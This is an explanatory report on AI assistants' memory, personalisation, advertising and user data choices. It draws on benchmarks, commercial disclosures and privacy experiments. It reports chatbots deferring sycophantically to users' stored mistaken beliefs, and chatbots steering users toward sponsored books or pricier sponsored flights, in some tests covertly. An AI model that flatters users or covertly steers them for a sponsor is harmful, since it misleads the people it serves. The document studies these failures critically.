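The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) quotes Josh Joseph, the center's chief AI scientist, on a user who mentions being stressed about money in an unrelated conversation. Weeks later the user asks for career advice, and the chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs instead of ones that might suit them better. Money worries can be a good reason to want a better-paid job, but the chatbot may give them too much weight without telling the user.

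*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this kind of leakage, agreement with stored beliefs, and requests where memory should help. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for agreement. Models differed widely, as these five show.

| Model | Let an irrelevant memory affect the answer | Deferred to the user's stored beliefs | Failed to make full use of relevant memories |
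|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91% | 100% | 12% |

The failure rates in the first two columns are high partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers used a program to search for combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad. If each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so a failure rate of 53% corresponds to about 22% per answer. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most irrelevant memories probably do much less harm than the ones in the test.

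### Preferences that the assistant remembers but does not use

An assistant that ignored its memories would avoid all these failures, but it would also ignore a nut allergy. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The chatbot stores the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

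The researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences in two ways. They asked directly about a preference, with questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and they set a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. They did worst with preferences about health and therapy, where mistakes can do the most harm.

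GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it could recall when its prompt contained the whole conversation history, and on 54.6% when the memory software Mem0 extracted the facts for it. So Mem0 did well at making preferences usable, although it did badly at preserving corrections. Models can easily act on a short, prominent note, including one they should ignore.

### The same question in different accounts

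All these tests used memories that researchers supplied. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) instead reports a test in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers compared the answers with those the same models gave without any user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history, but only 35% of the time in real accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, users' accounts gave all four answers, only one of which was correct.

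Personalisation may therefore make answers more varied across the population while narrowing what each person sees. However, the study compared real accounts with bare models, not accounts with memory on and off, so other differences, such as the apps' hidden instructions, may explain part of the gap.

The researchers also tested the models with simulated users on 514 questions from a standard knowledge test. One model's score could vary from user to user by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with a simulated user than without one.

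A company that tests a model only without memory is therefore not testing the product its users receive. It should ask the same questions with memory switched off and with many realistic histories, and report the worst results as well as the average. Wang, Ho and Koyejo point out that an educational model could seem safe for children in an ordinary test but become less safe as it builds up a history with a child.

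### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to retrieve fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried supplying only memories whose similarity to the request was above a threshold. At a threshold of 60%, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and agreement with stored beliefs from 88% to 14%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%, which is almost the same as switching memory off. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only to 31% and failures to use relevant memories rose only to 27%. Agreement with stored beliefs hardly changed, perhaps because a user's mistaken belief about a subject looks relevant to a question about it.

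A better approach may be to ask what the request reveals about the user's needs. Feng, Gan and colleagues built a method based on the following formula, where *i* is what the user wants, *q* is the request and *m* is the memory:

$$
P(i\mid q,m)\propto P(q\mid i,m)\times P(i\mid m)
$$

Suppose an assistant estimates from memory that when a user wants music, there is an 80% chance they want something rhythmic and a 20% chance they want something calm. They would ask for "music to help me sleep" 2% of the time if they wanted rhythmic music and 30% of the time if they wanted calm music. Once they make that request, the chance that they want calm music rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 79%.

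The method fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. This is promising, but the test included only bad answers, so it does not show how many good answers the method would spoil.

Changing what the system stores also reduces sycophancy. On the moral questions, Mem0's sycophancy rate was 41.0%. Warning the model that memories might be misconceptions reduced it to 26.5%, and including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%. Replacing the extracted memories with a prose summary of similar length reduced it the most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved recall. But each simulated user had only one short conversation, and Bensal and colleagues expect their summaries to work less well as histories grow and start to include contradictions.

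The assistant could also ask before using a memory, for instance, "Do you want your usual kind of music, or something calmer?" The earlier spreadsheet example shows why asking can be better than a doubtful guess, but none of these experiments compared the two.

Showing sources would let Joseph's job-seeker see that the advice drew on an old remark about money, and correct it. Companies can't rely on the model to include its sources unprompted, because the models in the finance tests rarely did. The software could list the memories it put in the prompt, though the list would not show which of them changed the answer. There is some evidence that labels also improve accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues found that adding reliability scores to information about the user partly restored accuracy for some models.

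Keeping separate memories for work, health and home would stop many facts from crossing between them. But it would also keep a peanut allergy mentioned in a work email from informing dinner suggestions, and it wouldn't fix a mistaken belief within one area. An exception would help if the system could reliably recognise safety information.

### Which failures better models may fix

A user who asks for sleep music and gets dance tracks will be annoyed, so companies have a good reason to fix the problem. Models that understand requests better should make fewer such mistakes, and GPT-5.2's 4% leakage rate suggests that large improvements are possible. Better models should also act on allergies more reliably. Fixing lost corrections and duplicated errors, however, requires better memory software, because no model can use a correction that the system has deleted.

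Agreement and narrow answers are harder to fix because users may like them. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at a colleague may rate an answer higher if it takes their side. Training a model on such ratings rewards agreement, and a more capable model may get better at working out what each user wants to hear. Users also can't mark an answer down for leaving out an option they never knew about.

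Companies can train models to resist this. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 to push back against errors like those in Writer's tests, although Writer did not test that model. To know whether such training works, a company has to measure accuracy separately from satisfaction. It also has to accept that some users will prefer the less accurate answer.

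## Who gains when the assistant knows the user?

Information about a user can make an assistant more valuable without making the user better off. In Brodsky's *When AI remembers everything*, the data governance expert Vasant Dhar says that people assume AI is working for them when it is really collecting from them. An assistant can do both, so the user's benefit depends on how the user and the companies divide the gain. Companies can take their share through advertising, prices and biased recommendations, or by making it hard for the user to leave.

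### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21 they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the free plan and Go, a low-cost paid plan, see the ads.

Suppose the vegetarian from earlier asks ChatGPT for a week of cheap dinners. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how one system writes the answer and a separate one chooses the ad. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and vectors, uses them to find matching ads, and uses a language model to select candidates. After checks on relevance, policy and the advertisers' budgets, an auction determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The winning ad, perhaps for a meal kit, appears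 below the answer.

This process can work with the current conversation alone. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the user's settings determine what else it can use.

| Setting | What can influence the choice of ad |
|---|---|
| Personalised ads off | The current chat, general location and language |
| Personalised ads on | Also, which ads the user has hidden or engaged with |
| Personalised ads on, with past chats and memory | Also, earlier conversations and stored memories |
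| Ad-free version of the free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and fewer features |

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the ads did not use past chats or memories. This is consistent with OpenAI's initial practice in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where it did not offer personalised ads, but not with the settings available elsewhere.

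OpenAI says advertisers never see a user's chats, memories or name, only totals such as views and clicks. But an advertiser can still reach someone because of a conversation it never reads. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, and gives health, mental health and politics as examples. It doesn't mention money troubles, and it lets some financial companies advertise, so a chat about an overdraft might still lead to an ad for a loan.

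Advertising also brings in data from outside the assistant. PPC Land reports that advertisers can match their own customer lists to ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or the advertising ID of an Android phone. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes how advertisers can tell OpenAI what people do after clicking an ad, such as making a purchase.

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to change what they see elsewhere. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and may then get recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of this use of their chats, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Meta does not base ads on conversations about religion, health, politics,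 sexual orientation and a few other subjects, but its list of excluded subjects does not include money.

People may also affect the ads their friends see. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, was unusually open in 2025 about why an AI company might want more data. heise online's *Perplexity wants to know more about you than Google* reports his view that questions to an AI are often about work and reveal less about people than their browsing does. Perplexity's planned browser, Comet, would therefore help it build better profiles for selling ads. Futurism quotes him: "We wanna get data, even outside the app to better understand you." He expected brands to pay much more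 for ads based on such profiles. He later said that users could opt out of the tracking, according to Nerdschalk's *Perplexity’s New Browser ‘Comet’ to Track All Online Activity for Hyper-Personalized Ads*.

These remarks show a motive for tracking, but Perplexity then moved away from advertising. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports that the company began removing ads in late 2025 because, an executive said, they had made users doubt every answer.

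### Prices and steering

Suppose the underwater photographer wants a flash trigger. An assistant with no information about the camera suggests one that is worth $100 to the photographer. If the assistant has that information, it finds a better match, worth $140 to the photographer. Both triggers cost the seller $50 and normally sell for $70.

| | Worth to the user | Price | User's gain | Seller's profit |
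|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | $100 | $70 | $30 | $20 |
| Tracking, ordinary price | $140 | $70 | $70 | $20 |
| Tracking, price set for this user | $140 | $135 | $5 | $85 |

In both cases with tracking, the better match creates an extra $40 of value. At the ordinary price, the photographer gets all of it. But if the seller also learns what the photographer would pay, it can take that $40 and another $25.

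Personal prices can help people with less money. Someone who would pay at most $60 would not buy the trigger at $70 but might buy it at $58, and the seller would still make $8. Competition also limits what a seller can charge, since the photographer won't pay $135 if another shop offers the same trigger for $72.

A cheaper shop protects the user from a high price only if the user finds it. An assistant that earns a commission from a more expensive shop could leave out the cheaper offer or describe the expensive one more favourably. This practice, called steering, can cost the user money even if each shop charges all its customers the same price.

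Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well chatbots can steer people. They asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a large Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

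| How the participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

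Choosing at random would give 20%. Placement alone made little difference, but persuasion roughly tripled the share. Labels barely helped, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. In the accuracy figures, anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people without labels, only 22.3% noticed any bias.

It is less clear how much the steering hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most of those who had chosen to keep their book still did. But ebooks are cheap and easy to replace, so the result might differ for a loan or a medical treatment. The experiment also did not vary how much the chatbot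 knew about each participant, so it does not show whether tracking makes steering stronger.

Users do have one simple defence, which is to ask for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative when the operator nudged them to. In a repeat with 12 models, a short request for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open models, and to zero for two from OpenAI. This presumably works because a table puts the prices side by side. But users who don't suspect that the assistant is steering them have no reason to ask for one.

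OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, its ads are more like the neutral placement in the ebook experiment than the persuasion. But OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click a business's ad talk to an agent sponsored by that business. These agents are closer to the experiment's version with labels, in which more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

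### Lock-in

A company can also gain from tracking because a user's history is hard to replace. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a product learns from data. Across-user (pooled) learning improves the product for everyone, as when drivers' data improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Within-user learning improves it only for the person who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns what temperature someone likes.

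In their model, a product is worth *s* + *f*(*N*) to a user, where *s* is its value without any data and *f*(*N*) is the value added by *N* periods of learning. Suppose an assistant is worth $10 a month to a new user, and each month of learning about that user raises its monthly value by $1, up to a maximum increase of $5. After five months it is worth $15 a month. A rival then appears that learns at the same rate but is worth $12 a month from the start. Any new user should choose the rival, but an existing user who switched would have to teach it everything again.

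| Month after switching | Old assistant | Rival | Total gain or loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $12 | −$3 |
| 2 | $15 | $13 | −$5 |
| 3 | $15 | $14 | −$6 |
| 4 | $15 | $15 | −$6 |
| 5 | $15 | $16 | −$5 |
| 6 | $15 | $17 | −$3 |
| 7 | $15 | $17 | −$1 |
| 8 | $15 | $17 | +$1 |

Switching pays off only in the eighth month, so a user who tries the rival for a week will conclude that it is worse. The old provider could therefore raise its price by almost $3 a month, or add equally annoying ads, and still keep this user. If learning never levelled off, the rival would always stay $3 behind. Portability would remove the problem if the rival could use the old profile equally well, because the rival would then be worth $17 immediately.

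The rival could also pay people to switch. Discounts of $3, $2 and $1 in the first three months would cover the user's losses, and the rival could charge more later. Hagiu and Wright show that this is why the company that creates the most value wins in their basic model, even if it starts with less data. They also find that within-user learning is less profitable for the winner than across-user learning, other things being equal. Users who look ahead know that a stronger rival would get them a better deal later, so the winner has to offer them a lower price now.

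But the model assumes that users know how much each product will improve, and that costs are high enough to keep prices above zero. A rival can't undercut a free assistant on price, although it could offer higher usage limits. Most assistants also learn both from the individual user and from all users together. Pooled learning will improve the provider that most people choose, so each user wants to choose the same one as everyone else. As a result, everyone may stay with the worse product.

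Even if the best company wins, its users may not gain. In a later article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright explain that as a leader gathers more data, its rivals put less pressure on it, so it can offer users a worse deal. But they think regulators should worry less about data than about networks such as Facebook, where people stay because their friends are there. Learning from data often levels off, and a rival can buy data or build better algorithms. They also warn that privacy rules can protect the leader, since a new company has more left to learn from its users.

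### Advertising and subscription incentives

The best argument for advertising is that it funds assistants for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 a year per user, though many of these users paid for a plan without ads or lived where ads had only just arrived. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription, the price of Perplexity's cheapest plan, brings in about the same revenue as ads for 240 users. For someone who can't spare $240 a year, a free assistant with ads may be far better than none.

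This argument makes a stronger case for ads than for tracking. Ads based only on the current conversation also earn money, so tracking supports free access only through the extra revenue it brings in. In the 2015 mobile advertising data discussed earlier, adding a person's past behaviour to the context raised estimated clicks by only about 8%. OpenAI could measure how much of its free service depends on tracking by comparing revenue per user with and without personalised ads.

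A subscription business has to keep its users willing to pay, which gives it a stronger reason not to betray them. Suppose a company can earn a commission *c* by steering a user to a worse product. The user notices with probability *n*, and leaves after noticing with probability *l*, which costs the company the future profit *M* it expected from that user. Steering is profitable if

$$
c>n\times l\times M
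$$

In the ebook experiment, 22.3% of people noticed any bias. If *n* is that share and half of those who notice would leave, steering a subscriber worth $60 in future profit makes money only when the commission exceeds about $6.70. For a free user worth $3, the threshold is about 33 cents. Lock-in weakens the subscriber's protection, because if only one in ten of those who notice would leave, the subscriber threshold falls to about $1.30.

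The formula leaves out publicity, which might be the stronger deterrent. If a newspaper caught a company steering its users, the company could lose millions of them at once. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, so an ad-funded company also has trust to protect.

Paying for an assistant does not guarantee that it serves the user, either. Subscribers may like flattery, and they may stay because their profile is hard to replace. OpenAI shows ads to subscribers on its paid Go plan. Companies that drop ads can also bring them back. *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, notes that one Perplexity executive did not rule this out.

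### When more data serves the user

More data makes a user better off if

$$
\Delta V>\Delta P+\Delta S+\Delta R
$$

Here Δ*V* is the extra value of the best answers and products the assistant can offer, Δ*P* is the rise in what the user pays, Δ*S* is the extra loss from steering and unwanted ads, and Δ*R* is the loss of privacy. For the photographer, Δ*V* is $40. At the ordinary price, the data is worth sharing if the photographer values the lost privacy at less than $40. At the personal price, Δ*P* is $65, so the photographer loses even if they place no value on privacy. Lock-in has no separate term because it lets the company raise *P* and *S* later, so each term covers the whole time the user expects to use the assistant.

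Several facts would help to show whether the condition holds:

- **Prices:** Accounts with different histories get the same price for the same product.
- **Recommendations:** A company's products do not appear more often in answers after it starts to advertise.
- **Regret:** People remain happy with what they bought after seeing the alternatives that the assistant left out.
- **Loyalty:** Long-standing users get terms as good as those for new ones.

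Outsiders could check prices and recommendations with test accounts, as researchers did for Google and Bing. Finding out why an ad or a recommendation appeared is harder. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that even advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system generates to match ads to chats, and that OpenAI has no plans for reports on individual prompts. This protects users' conversations, but it also means that only OpenAI can check the matching.

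OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the early ads did not affect its measures of consumer trust, but gives no figures. Trust would also be a poor test of whether a chatbot steers its users. In the ebook experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used search, even when the chatbot was trying to sell them a sponsored book.

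## Would users accept the trade?

Most ChatGPT users in one survey leaned towards letting a chatbot use their past chats, but not their email, search history or devices, to give them better answers. Their choices in practice are harder to predict, because people often share data they say they want to protect, and no major provider appears to have published how many of its users turn personalisation on or off.

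Surveys are the weakest evidence, because people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary offer. Experiments can put real money at stake, though usually only a little. Real choices are the best evidence of what people do, but most of the published figures concern advertising and cookies, and people's choices depend partly on how the company asks.

### What people say they would share

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users whether they would give chatbots access to four kinds of data in exchange for more personalised answers. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral. The researchers then offered a premium subscription worth $200 a month instead of personalisation.

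| Data | Average agreement, for more personalised answers | Average agreement, for the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Past chats | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

On average, people were willing to share only their past chats, whichever of the two rewards they were offered. The provider usually has these chats already, so sharing them gives away less than sharing email would. The result suggests that the average user would be unwilling to share the Gmail and search history that Google's Personal Intelligence draws on.

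Answers about sharing search history varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.6 points, so Tran and colleagues go too far in concluding that respondents uniformly rejected sharing the other data. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 30% of respondents would have been on the willing side of neutral. The subscription also raised the average for email by 8 points and spread the answers out more, so it may have persuaded a minority while most people's answers barely changed.

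The subscription was probably worth much less than $200 to most respondents, since only about 15% of them had a paid ChatGPT plan. A Harvard analysis of card data found that just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone happy with the free version might refuse the subscription but accept $200 in cash.

People were also wary of letting their chats affect other products, as chats with Meta AI already do. They were close to neutral about using chats to improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9), but opposed using them to moderate the content on their social media (32.6).

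In another part of the survey, each person rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. Ratings improved when the user had consented in advance or when someone had removed personal details. Who received the chats and why made no measurable difference, so advertising was about as acceptable as improving the user's experience with AI. This seems to conflict with the idea that people care what their data is for, but respondents disliked most of the scenarios, which averaged 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness. They may also have skimmed, since the 30 paragraphs were similar and differed in up to seven details. Every scenario involved sharing chats with an organisation, so none tested an assistant using a chat to answer the same user later.

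In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, 530 people rated six methods of personalisation, rather than types of data, for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. The researchers combined these ratings into an acceptability score out of 100. Active methods, such as learning from ratings or stated preferences, averaged 74.2, and passive ones averaged 52.5. Chat history came in between, because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. People were least comfortable with methods that used physical responses or psychological traits.

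These people may be more open to personalisation than most, since they had all agreed to return for a second study. The share who asked for personalised guidance when describing how an AI should behave rose from 42.2% in 2023 to 49.8% in 2025. But they preferred to choose what the assistant learned about them, whereas ChatGPT writes almost all of its memories without being asked.

There is little survey evidence on tracking outside the assistant. *REMORA* (2026) describes a survey of 50 people about an assistant that would listen to their conversations with their consent and help them remember what was said. Although 92% had at least slight concerns about privacy, 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to using one. Many of that 64% may have answered "maybe".

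### What the national polls add

National polls have much larger and more representative samples, but they ask about AI in general. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. About half used chatbots, so at least a fifth of adults must use them despite expecting this harm.

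Six in ten people who did not use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next. A CNN poll reported by Good Morning America in June found that 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users.

These polls show that worry is common, but not how many people would refuse a particular offer. For example, someone can distrust OpenAI and still want ChatGPT to remember a nut allergy.

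### What people choose when money is at stake

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between two baskets of goods in an imaginary online shop. The standard basket earned them 20 coins and a basket personalised by AI earned them 35, at 50 coins to the dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to share data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins.

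Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%. For them, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard one. Others knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one, so someone who cared only about average winnings had no reason to refuse it.

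People might still refuse because they dislike gambling rather than because they value privacy. To separate the two motives, the researchers gave a neutral group the same chance of the same loss, but from a random surcharge instead of a leak. This group also had to share data to get the personalised basket.

| What might cause the loss | Chose personalisation when the chance was 30% | Chose personalisation when the chance was 10–50% |
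|---|---|---|
| Random surcharge | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of data about preferences | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | about 50% | 34% |

A possible leak put people off no more than a possible surcharge when they knew the odds, but it put off many more when the odds were vague. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to fear the worst when the odds are vague, and that a leak also feels like a betrayal. The difference between the two types of data could be due to chance.

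Users of real assistants almost never know the odds of a leak, so they are closer to the group with vague odds. If they react the same way, a company could persuade more of them to opt in by giving credible figures for the risk. But participants in the experiment could gain at most 15 coins, or 30 cents, from personalisation, and they knew this in advance. A user deciding whether to connect Gmail to an assistant has much more at stake and does not know how much the answers will improve.

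Participants could also bid for a label that would guarantee no leaks in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins in money, because anyone who paid more would do better with the standard basket. People who had chosen personalisation bid 17.7 coins on average and the others bid 13.6, which the researchers take as evidence of strong demand for certainty about privacy.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The neutral group bid about as much to avoid the surcharge, so people may have been paying to avoid any uncertain loss. Bids could also range from 0 to 30, so people who didn't know what to bid and chose a number near the middle would have averaged about 15. Later bids are better evidence that people dislike leaks for their own sake. After learning that their data had leaked, people raised their bids by about 3 coins, whereas those who had to pay the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

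Explaining how an AI works may affect people's willingness to share data less than explaining the risk does. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people a fictitious sleep app and asked how willing they would be to share data about subjects such as their physical and mental health and sexual activity. The researchers told them that the advice came from a human expert, a transparent AI or an opaque one.

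Average willingness to share data on a 7-point scale was 5.85 for the expert, 5.82 for the transparent AI and 6.02 for the opaque one, and the differences could be due to chance. People noticed that one AI was more transparent, but this didn't make them more willing to share. The scores were so high that they had little room to rise, and nobody had to hand over any data. The explanation covered how the AI produced its advice, but a user worried about privacy may care more about who else can see the data.

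Small payments seem to have a larger effect. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), researchers asked people whether they would sell their data from the social network X. Offers of payment, with suggested prices of $0.25 to $1.75, raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking for a donation. Neither higher prices within a marketplace nor a privacy feature had any further effect. People may care less about the exact amount than about getting something in return, and better answers could also be that return.

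### Apple's tracking prompt

The best-known figures on users' real choices about tracking come from the iPhone. Since April 26, 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users for targeted advertising. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as effectively a change from opt-out to opt-in.

Adjust, which analyses app data for marketers, found that 16% of users agreed to tracking in May 2021, and the figure was 25% in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. It reached 38% in early 2026 (Adjust, 2026). Adjust's rival AppsFlyer had reported 50% a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025). IT Brief UK gives AppsFlyer's figures as 47% in Germany and just under 51% in France. The two companies' figures for the same prompt differ too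 much for either to be treated as the share of people who accept tracking.

The rates also leave out some of the people most opposed to tracking. Adjust (2025) counts only users who saw the prompt, but iPhone owners can stop apps from asking. If 20 of 100 owners did this and 38% of the other 80 agreed to tracking, only about 30 of the 100 would have agreed.

Adjust thinks that better prompts and users' greater familiarity with them probably contributed to the rise in opt-in rates since 2021. If so, some of the rise came from companies learning how to ask, and people's views on tracking may have changed less than the rates did.

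The rates can't be applied directly to AI assistants. People might be more willing to share data for better answers than for advertising, which offers them little in return. But they might also be less willing, because a conversation about depression is much more private than a record of which games someone has installed.

### Cookie banners and defaults

Cookies are small files that let websites recognise visitors. Researchers can test how the design of cookie consent banners affects people's choices by showing different banners to similar people and comparing what they choose.

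*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment on cookie consent banners. When the design did not push people either way, they accepted all cookies more than half the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks led many people to choose one that was easier to reach. Many also closed the banner without choosing, which left the default setting in place. In a survey by Farronato and colleagues, people were often confused about what the default was.

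Other experiments confirm that small obstacles matter. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing the refuse button from the first page of a banner raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points. Many wording changes have no significant effect.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) compares two experiments. People agreed about nine times in ten in the first, but only 53.2% of the time in the second, where the designs favoured refusal. In the second experiment, making it harder to agree multiplied the odds of agreement by 0.38, which would reduce a 60% agreement rate to 36%. Yet people said they felt more in control when one of the options was harder to reach, so a company can't show that users had a fair choice by asking whether they felt in control.

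*(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of cookie notices, gives the most extreme estimate. It concludes that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if every option were off by default and users had to agree to each purpose separately.

People see cookie banners so often that they may click whatever dismisses them. They might think harder about a request they see only once, from an assistant they use every day. Still, a company that gets 90% consent has to show that its users wanted the feature and didn't just choose the easiest way past the screen.

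### The missing figures for chatbots

Such figures would be especially useful for chatbots, where companies often choose settings in their own favour. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. OpenAI does this on personal plans, but it has separate settings for training and memory, so it could count how many people accept personalisation but refuse training. It does not appear to have published figures for either setting.

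Wang and colleagues came close to measuring this in a study of the answers that real accounts received. They asked ChatGPT users whether they knew about its memory, planned to delete anything from it and would use it in future, but their paper does not report the replies. About half of the 1,606 people who started the study, which covered ChatGPT and Gemini, did not finish. Some were reluctant to create or log into a chatbot account, and others were frustrated by slow chatbots.

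The number of people who use an assistant with memory doesn't measure how many would accept the trade. Where memory is on by default, as it is for individual Claude users, that number can include people who have never heard of the feature.

### Why people share what they say they want to protect

The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive, but 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. At least 29% must have both considered chats sensitive and used them to discuss health.

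This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Patients give doctors sensitive information because they want help, and they still expect it to stay private. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) found that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in the result. Telling a chatbot a secret to get advice doesn't mean agreeing to have it stored. Liking a personalised answer isn't consent to data collection either, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* warns companies not to treat a prediction that someone will like such an answer as consent.

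Some behaviour is harder to reconcile with what people say. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, studied 3,108 MIT undergraduates (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017) who were choosing a digital wallet for Bitcoin. Small incentives persuaded students to give up private data even if they had said they cared about privacy. Small differences in effort also affected how well their choices protected their privacy. The researchers created these differences by randomising the order of the wallets' listed features (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*). Reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection made students less likely to avoid surveillance.

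One explanation is that people care only a little about privacy. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally don't seem willing to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy". The cookie experiments partly support this, since users accepted everything in more than half of their choices when refusing was just as easy. If this is the whole explanation, most users would be content to trade their data for modestly better answers.

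But weak preferences are hard to distinguish from friction, the time and effort needed to act on a preference. A student who picks a wallet because of what comes first on the screen may still value privacy and may not have compared the wallets at all. Friction has the strongest evidence of any explanation, because randomised experiments have found its effects among both MIT students and ordinary web users.

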